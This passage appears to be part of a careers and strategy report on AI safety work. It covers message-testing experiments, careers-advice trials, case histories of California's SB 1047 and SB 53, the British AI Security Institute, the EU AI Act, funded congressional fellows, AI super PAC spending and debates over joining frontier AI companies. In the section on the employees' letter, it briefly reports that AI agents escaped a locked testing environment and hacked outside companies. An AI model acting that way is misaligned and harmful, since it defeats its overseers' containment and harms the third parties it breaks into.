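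Campaigners and journalists also have to decide which dangers to talk about. Critics often object that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

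Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

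Hoes and Gilardi's results should reassure someone who wants to write about catastrophic risk. But participants answered questions soon after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. Newspapers and legislatures also have limited time, so they could neglect one subject for another even if readers can worry about both.

Making people worried is easier than getting them to act. In March 2026 the research organisation Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the scores on an index of willingness to act:

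| Harm from AI | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a promise to do so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing messages on 1,063 people. It recommends talking about closer dangers, such as unemployment and damage to mental health.

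The lab had warned in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, that messages might work in an experiment but fail in a campaign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* answers this worry with real events. About 300 people attended a London protest about extinction risk, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison isn't fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest takes most of a day.

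A campaign can also attract support for the wrong policy. People who join because data centres use too much water may be satisfied when a company builds one somewhere else, which does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. An organiser who wants rules for testing dangerous models would need to find out whether these supporters will back those rules too. The best message for politicians may be different, since ControlAI gathered its signatures with a statement about extinction.

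### Two trials of careers advice

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work that benefits animals, ran two randomised trials of services much like those in AI safety. One tested a single advice call of about an hour, similar to the calls 80,000 Hours offers, and the other tested an online course of about nine weeks. In each trial, the charity offered the service to about half the applicants and told the rest that it couldn't help them.

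| | Advice call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Offered the service | 68 | 161 |
| Took it up | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course |
| Finished | 62 | 42 |

Six months after people applied, the charity surveyed both groups about their attitudes, career plans, actions and expected impact. It compared everyone it had offered the service, including those who never used it, with everyone it hadn't. This is the right method, because people who finish a course are likely to be more determined than those who give up.

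The results looked encouraging. People offered a call were about 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they had found a new role in which they could do more for animals. Their estimates of their own future impact also rose, by an average of a quarter of a point on the scale. People offered the course were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to report small changes to their long-term career plans. Neither service had much effect on attitudes.

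Many people didn't answer the second survey, and the control group was less likely to answer than the people who had been offered help. This can make the advice look effective when it isn't. Suppose 30 of 100 people in each group change jobs, so the advice has no effect. In the group that received advice, 27 of those 30 reply because they are grateful, along with 43 of the other 70, so the survey shows that 39% changed jobs. In the control group, half of the job changers and half of the others reply, so the survey shows 30%. The advice then seems to have raised the rate by nine points.

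Another organisation, Rethink Priorities, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Trials this small could easily miss a real benefit, so this isn't evidence that the advice was useless. The charity also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7 to 13 months after they applied, which avoided most of the problem of missing replies. It considered these results promising too, but the ratings were subjective and many people would have needed longer to change jobs.

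The charity guessed that the course was slightly better value, because it took less staff time per applicant and could grow cheaply. A commenter who had advised on the study thought the evidence was not strong enough to support this. People who applied for a call already knew more about effective altruism than people who applied for the course, so a difference in results could be due to the applicants rather than the service.

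### What a trial in AI safety would need

A trial of AI safety careers advice would need many more people, especially if it tested a short course. Let *p* be the share of people who would work in the field without the service and *q* the share who would with it. A common approximation for the number needed in each group is:

people per group = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The table's first row uses 80,000 Hours' estimate for BlueDot, which implies that the courses raised the share from 900 to 1,000 out of 7,000. The other two rows are invented.

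| Service | Share without it | Share with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's courses, on 80,000 Hours' assumption | 12.9% | 14.3% | about 9,000 |
| A more influential course | 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| A full-time fellowship | 45% | 60% | about 170 |

A trial that could confirm 80,000 Hours' assumption would need 18,000 people, more than BlueDot had taught in total when it reported passing 10,000. A trial in a fellowship would be more practical. GovAI had 81 fellows in 2025, so it would need a little over two years to enrol enough people, even if it filled every place by lottery. Several programmes could instead combine their results.

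Fellowships are unlikely to give up choosing their best applicants, but they could admit the strongest as usual, reject those who are clearly unsuitable and draw lots among the rest. The result would apply only to that middle group, but selectors are least certain about these applicants anyway. A course with unlimited places could make a random half of its applicants wait a year, but this would not reveal effects that take longer than a year to appear.

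The organisers would also have to find nearly everyone again after two or three years. They could ask all applicants for permission to check their LinkedIn pages, and pay people well to answer a final survey. The commenter on the animal advocacy trials, who suggested both methods, also recommended that whoever rates the jobs shouldn't know who received the service. For AI safety, the raters should also record what each person gave up and whether they had joined a company that builds frontier AI.

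Competition for jobs creates a harder problem. Suppose 50 of 100 winners and 50 of 100 losers would have found jobs without the fellowship. The fellowship makes the winners more attractive to employers, and they take ten jobs that the losers would have had. Then 60% of winners and 40% of losers find jobs, an apparent gain of 20 points, but the field still has only 100 new workers. To detect this, the organisers could ask each fellow's employer who its second choice was, and whether it would otherwise have hired that person or left the job vacant.

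## Case histories of AI policy and the people who worked on it

Researchers can test briefings for legislators in a randomized trial, but not whole AI laws or institutions. To study those, they have to reconstruct who did the work, what changed and what would probably have happened otherwise. Since 2023, people without technical training have helped to produce a state law in California, a testing institute in London and a set of EU legal duties. Others have taken donor-funded posts in Washington that became controversial.

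### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who introduced both California bills, is a lawyer who used to work for San Francisco's city attorney. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop and promote it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which also campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine-learning researcher, but much of the work in the state capital was legal and political. Nathan Calvin, who worked on the bill for the Action Fund, is a lawyer, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice while in high school.

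Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill.

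Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach. It was led by two computer scientists, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill about whistleblowers and public computing. After the experts published their final report in June, he added duties for AI developers, and Newsom signed the bill in September.

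| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 training operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
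| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down promptly | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation that causes serious harm, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |
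| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

The provisions that survived mostly make companies disclose what they are doing, while the dropped provisions would have let the state require them to change it. A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak safety plan and following it.

SB 53 became weaker in the legislature. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that the bill's supporters accepted to reduce opposition. The changes removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and ended the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying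 by the technology industry.

Small changes in the definitions may matter as much as the lost audits. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If criminals stole a frontier model, that clause would not require the developer to report the theft before someone was hurt, when a warning would be most useful.

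The new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that critics had wanted stronger safeguards. An engineer on another team who learns of a falsified safety report would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

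SB 53 had several advantages that its predecessor lacked. Newsom could sign it as the work of his own experts, and Anthropic supported it. The legislature acknowledges in the text that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law required less change from them. New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, so California might eventually have copied New York even if Wiener had done nothing.

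Even so, SB 1047 probably brought the law forward. The same senator wrote both bills, two of the three sponsors were the same, and Newsom convened the experts in response to the bill he had vetoed. Without SB 1047, California would probably have had no expert report in June 2025 and no frontier AI law that September. Any one participant's contribution is much harder to estimate. If Calvin had taken a different job in 2024, the Action Fund would presumably have hired another lawyer, and nobody has shown how the text would have differed.

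By late 2026 SB 53 had influenced other states more clearly than it had reduced any danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have since followed. California's emergency services office doesn't have to publish its first summary of reported incidents until 2027, and individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the reports have prevented harm.

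*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, calls the law a "critical first step". It recommends that California strengthen outside assessment of models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Several of its contributors also worked on the governor's expert report, so they are partly judging the results of their own advice.

Some of what Newsom vetoed in SB 1047 may return. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a September 2026 order in which Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and kill switches. California has also passed two laws on AI audits, but neither requires developers to be audited. If the state adopts a shutdown rule in 2027, someone who worked on SB 1047 could reasonably claim to have helped, even though the bill appeared to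 have failed three years earlier.

Moses also cites Nikola Jurkovic's estimate that only 15 full-time equivalents work on AI safety legislation in California. If that is roughly right, one more capable person could noticeably increase the amount of work done. But a federal Justice Department task force targets state AI laws, including California's, so years of that work could still have no effect.

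### The British institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, had studied engineering at Cambridge, co-founded a concert-alert company, and become an investor in start-ups. In a recent Financial Times essay, he had urged companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". Henry de Zoete, who advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI, had been a ministerial adviser and had co-founded a business that found customers cheaper energy. Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who directed the taskforce, came from the prime minister's private office.

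Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute when he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institute needed experienced machine-learning researchers to test models, as well as people who could get money from the Treasury, negotiate access with companies and persuade researchers to accept government salaries. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had written a doctorate on the politics of emerging technologies and had worked on governance at GovAI and OpenAI.

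Within about a year, Britain went from having no government AI safety team to testing some frontier models before their release. The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

Sunak had many reasons to act besides anyone's advice. ChatGPT had made AI a leading news story, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a public statement about extinction risk in May 2023, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met him that month. He also wanted Britain to lead on something after it left the European Union. The government would probably have set up some kind of AI body without Hogarth or de Zoete. They more plausibly influenced the details, such as the early focus on catastrophic risks and the decision to hire senior researchers instead of paying consultants for reports.

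In February 2025 the Labour government changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth said that security had been its focus from the start. The new remit kept most of the work that matters to people worried mainly about catastrophe, but researchers who study discrimination lost a possible source of support in government.

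The timing suggests that politicians had come to see "safety" as an unhelpful word. A few days earlier the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the American institute dropped the word from its name later that year. In 2026 the British institute was still testing models, but it still had no power to block their release.

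### Brussels

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use. A program that screened job applicants would face strict rules, for example, while one that recommended films would face hardly any. This suited products with a single purpose but left a gap for general-purpose models, which customers can use for either task.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, was one of the groups that campaigned to close the gap. Most of the people who negotiated the law were politicians, lawyers and officials. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on it, had been a judge and Romania's interior minister. Kai Zenner, an aide to another member and one of the best-known staffers who worked on the law, had studied politics.

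The dates help to separate the campaigners' influence from ChatGPT's. France proposed duties for general-purpose AI while it chaired the member states' negotiations in the first half of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the idea didn't depend on the public excitement that followed. But the stricter rules for the most powerful models came later, when ChatGPT was already well known in Brussels, and it may have influenced them.

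Those rules nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for these models with codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European start-ups such as France's Mistral. After three days of final bargaining, negotiators kept the duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

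The Act left the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and nearly 1,000 people took part. Some of the 13 were computer scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio, and others were lawyers and policy specialists. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies should govern risk, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was one of its vice-chairs. Marta Ziosi, who helped lead the group on risk assessment, later contributed to *Trust but Verify*.

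The experts finished the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must satisfy the Act another way. The Act's duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

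Credit for these rules is harder to assign than in California. Twenty-seven governments, hundreds of members of Parliament and many lobbyists shaped the text, and many of the negotiations were private. A campaigner may have persuaded a French official in 2022, or the official may have noticed the gap without help, since it was fairly obvious. Individual contributions to the code may be easier to judge because it went through several public drafts. Anyone could compare the drafts and find a sentence that appeared after a particular organisation had asked for it.

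### Funded fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for a network of AI staff across Washington. Fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, were working in federal departments and on congressional committees that dealt with AI. Congressional offices have small budgets and few experts, so they often welcome such fellows.

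Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. They also worried that strict licensing rules would protect the leading AI companies from competitors. The funder had financial and personal ties to some of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

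Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda for its fellows. They work under the direction of their host offices, which can reject a candidate or ignore a memo. This answers the charge that the donor tells fellows what to write, but a donor who pays for 20 people with similar concerns still makes those concerns more common in Congress, even without giving orders. A senator's office that would never have hired an AI specialist may accept a free one, and that person decides which experts to call first.

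AI companies used a similar arrangement. In December 2023 Politico reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, had set up a group of AI fellows with money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. The association said that its funders didn't choose or place the fellows. The practice of subsidising congressional staff is much older than AI safety. If it is a problem, Congress could solve most of it by paying for its own experts.

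Politico found stronger evidence of influence in another case that month. Researchers at RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped the White House draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The placement programmes have grown since then, but Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI, so if donors hoped the programmes would lead to one, they haven't succeeded. Fellows may have had less visible effects, such as on hearings, budgets or the wording of a letter to an agency. Nobody has compared offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one.

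Few people write, study or fund AI policy, even now. *Trust but Verify* names 18 writers and advisers, six of whom had changed jobs by the time it came out in November 2026. Two had joined Coefficient Giving and one was at OpenAI. Cuéllar, who had helped to lead the governor's expert group, was at Anthropic, which has to comply with SB 53. Michael Chen had joined California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports. People who expect to work for a company or funder one day have a reason not to offend it. The moves themselves aren't evidence of wrongdoing, though, and the emergency services office needs somebody who understands the reports it has to interpret.

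### Election money

By 2026 both sides of the argument over AI regulation were spending openly on elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money did not go towards elections, and that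 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

The main test was Alex Bores's campaign for Congress in Manhattan. Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Total outside spending passed $40 million, which made it the most expensive House primary of the year. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, a fellow legislator and former aide to the retiring congressman.

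Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat doesn't show that supporting AI regulation ended his campaign. Lasher had his own local support, and Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) write in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores also had to answer for having worked at Palantir, whose immigration contracts many Democrats dislike. If Lasher votes for the same AI rules that Bores would have supported, the $15 million that Public First spent changed very little. But Bores could have written such rules himself, which may matter more than his vote.

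Before the primary, Bores warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI. They may have, but this would be hard to detect because legislators seldom announce that they have decided not to introduce a bill.

Wiener did better. In November he won the San Francisco congressional seat that Pelosi was giving up, defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Writing two AI safety bills didn't prevent him from winning, but it's unclear whether the bills helped, since he had represented the city for years and was at least as well known for his work on housing.

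Neither network could reliably turn money into victories in November:

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres | Graham lost |
| Senate, Nebraska | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts from Public First's Republican arm | Ricketts won |
| House, Florida's 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, $857,000 for his opponent from Public First's Republican arm | Moskowitz won |
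| House, Montana's 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint from Leading the Future's Republican arm | Flint conceded |

Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have cost her votes. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night, and many Republicans who had no help from AI companies lost. The results are better evidence that money couldn't overcome a bad year for Republicans than that voters chose candidates for their views on AI.

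AI groups had become cautious by then. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had launched with about $100 million and still had just over $20 million after the election, so it can easily afford to oppose another state legislator in 2028.

### When advocacy divides the parties

American support for regulating AI is broad. 80,000 Hours cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little. A campaigner can still lose one party's support because of how a proposal is framed, what it requires or who promotes it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how this happened in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, before most legislators had strong views on AI.

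Of the 7,355 state legislators invited to answer a survey, 129 took part. Republicans and Democrats agreed on general questions. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73% saw its social and ethical risks as a major concern. The parties disagreed about the role of government. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving the government more staff and expertise on AI, so proposals to expand a testing institute may get less support from them.

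Four case studies show how a bill can gain or lose one party's support. In one, an Idaho Republican proposed in 2019 that courts use software to decide who gets bail only if it was free of bias. Opponents doubted that such bias existed. The sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked, and the bill then passed unanimously. The bail industry, whose business the software threatened, also helped by drafting amendments and testifying.

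In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, Republicans opposed a proposal to make some of these employers report applicants' race, although it included no penalties. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on party lines after insurers and civil rights groups testified on opposite sides. A stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes the next year. Six academics had supported it, and its sponsors had presented it as a bill about schools as well as the police.

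Jacobson and colleagues conclude that campaigners can keep the support of both parties if they stress transparency, involve academics and avoid subjects that already divide the parties. They call the choice of subject "subsystem shopping". They also warn that agreement on a weak rule may be a pseudo-consensus, in which Democrats support the rule as a first step and Republicans support it to prevent further regulation.

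SB 53 fits part of this account. Wiener gave up mandatory audits but kept transparency, and he could cite a report by respected academics. The state senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 is weaker evidence than it looks, because senators voted before he added the main duties for developers. The conflict over SB 1047 fits less well. Its most important opponents were Democrats, including the governor, who vetoed it, so a campaigner who had worried only about Republicans would have been unprepared for the main opposition.

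The survey also has serious limits, since only about 2% of legislators replied, none of them from California, and those with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer. With four cases, Jacobson and colleagues can't separate the effect of academic witnesses from the effects of other differences between an insurance bill and a police bill.

An organiser who joins the campaign against data centres may gain thousands of supporters but lose the Republican votes needed for a law on dangerous models. Stan reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes ratings of members of Congress from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (enthusiastic). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, though their views on AI in general were more mixed.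 AI-sceptic groups had also spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

### One person's part in a law

A case history can sometimes show that a person changed the text of a policy. Suppose an aide claims credit for SB 53's rule that companies must report imminent danger within 24 hours. A historian could look for a memo in which the aide proposed the rule, check whether the rule first appeared in a later draft, and see if anyone had proposed it earlier. Opponents are useful witnesses because a lobbyist who complains that the aide refused to drop the rule has no reason to flatter the aide.

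Even a complete paper trail can't show what would have happened without the aide. New York's bill already had a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so another aide might have copied it with a similar result. The memo also can't show whether the rule made anyone safer. Any credit would have to be divided among the aide, the sponsor, the committee chair and the governor, for instance by the Shapley rule.

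The choice of cases is another problem. Jacobson and colleagues report that states considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms in the period they studied. They found that 19 had become law and that five of those regulated AI, and they examined four. They chose enacted laws partly because these leave better records, and they acknowledge that they could not directly observe cases where partisanship had stopped a law from passing.

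Studying only successful campaigns can mislead. Suppose campaigners work on 100 bills and ten pass. Eight of the ten had the support of an expert report, so a historian who studies only those ten may conclude that a report is the key to success. But if 72 of the 90 failed bills also had one, the success rate was 10% both with a report (8 of 80) and without (2 of 20).

Lobbyists can exploit the same error. A spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC boasted that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the PAC had won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A think tank could produce an equally impressive record by endorsing bills certain to pass.

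Judgments of these efforts also depend on when they are made. In October 2024 SB 1047 looked like a damaging failure that had united much of the industry against AI safety laws, but a year later it looked like the first draft of SB 53. Biden's executive order seemed a great success for the people who had worked on it, until Trump revoked it 15 months after it was signed.

A fairer history would start with every AI safety bill introduced in a given year, including those that never got a hearing, and record who worked on each one. It would follow the bills for several years and interview aides who left politics after their bills failed as well as those whose bills became law.

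## Whether to take a governance job inside an AI company

Several people who helped write rules for AI have joined companies that must follow them. People in AI safety disagree sharply about whether joining such a company is a good use of a career. Nearly all the evidence is testimony from people who joined, stayed or left. Most of them are researchers, so a lawyer or policy analyst has to work out which of their reasons apply outside research.

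### What an employee can do from inside

The main argument for joining is access. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that people design better safety procedures for a company when they can see its systems and talk to the staff who will follow the procedures. An outside researcher may learn about a dangerous model only when the company announces it.

Writing a safety framework matters more now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Suppose a draft promises "appropriate action" if a model could help someone make a pathogen. If a policy manager changes this to a promise to delay the release until an outside tester has checked the safeguards, the state can enforce that promise. A less worried manager might keep the vague wording, which the company could satisfy by doing almost nothing.

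One company's framework can also influence others. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up its models prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Anthropic's policy did come first, but the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that November.

Employees may also affect what the company tells legislators. Anthropic's support made SB 53 easier to sign, and someone who persuades executives to back a bill may achieve more than a dozen outside campaigners. But outsiders can't tell how much policy staff, rather than the executives themselves, shaped Anthropic's decision to support the bill.

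Some of this work suits people from the humanities. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) described moving from the field's main funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

The last argument is career capital. 80,000 Hours considers these companies among the best places to build it for work in AI, because employees learn how the technology and the industry operate and meet many of the people who will shape both. However, governments and outside testers value independence, so they may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they have to judge.

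### The employees' letter

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

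The signatories turned to the government because the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but each expects to fall behind if it slows down alone. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, adds that an agreement between companies to restrain themselves could currently break competition law.

The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried and can say so without losing their jobs, but much weaker evidence that they can change what their employers do. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, and OpenAI said in its own statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Signing also took little courage, since the chief scientist signed too. A better test of employees' influence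 would be a letter in which they demanded something the companies had refused.

### How the work can do harm

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers "No" to anyone considering a job at a frontier company, arguing that these companies mainly speed up progress towards machines that nobody can control. A policy manager doesn't train models, but can still help the company grow by reassuring regulators, customers and investors.

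Replaceability makes this harder to judge. In an invented example, an applicant would do 20 units of good a year by strengthening the safety framework and 12 units of harm by making the company look trustworthy. The next-best candidate, a conventional corporate lawyer, would do 5 units of good and the same 12 of harm. Leaving aside what each would do elsewhere, hiring the applicant is 15 units better. But the applicant's background in AI safety may lead officials to trust them more than the lawyer. If that trust raises the applicant's harm to 30 units, hiring them is 3 units worse than hiring the lawyer, despite the stronger framework.

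The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, made the best-known appeal against these jobs in October 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he addresses "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He says he used to dismiss colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and he asks readers to reflect honestly on whether they want to take part in work that may be leading humanity towards catastrophe. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that America must beat China in that race, or that one American company must beat another.

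Bengio acknowledges that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Even if his main claim is true, it doesn't settle the question for one person, because safety staff who fail to stop the race could still make it less dangerous. If only the most worried employees leave, the least worried will write the safety frameworks, but if hundreds leave together, the company loses skills and credibility that it can't quickly replace. Bengio's appeal is therefore stronger as a call for many people to act together than as advice to a single policy analyst.

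Employees also can't speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. It stopped after a public outcry. In 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Most employers would dismiss people for leaking secrets, but an AI company's secrets may include facts that the public needs. Carlsmith showed the post about joining Anthropic to both employers' communications staff before publishing it, so readers can't know whether it would have been franker without that review.

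Pay can affect judgement too. Companies often give staff shares that become theirs only after they have worked there for a certain time. Suppose a policy manager will receive the first $100,000 of shares after a year. With two months left, staying is worth $50,000 a month on top of salary, which is a strong incentive to put off any doubts. Loyalty can have the same effect more slowly. 80,000 Hours warns that people whose colleagues take the risks less seriously may come to do the same, even if nobody has given them a good argument.

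### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and called on other staff to rethink their work. His post had 159 million views within days (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*).

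Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%, but believed that Anthropic was "trying its best". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes Hubinger as admitting that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe.

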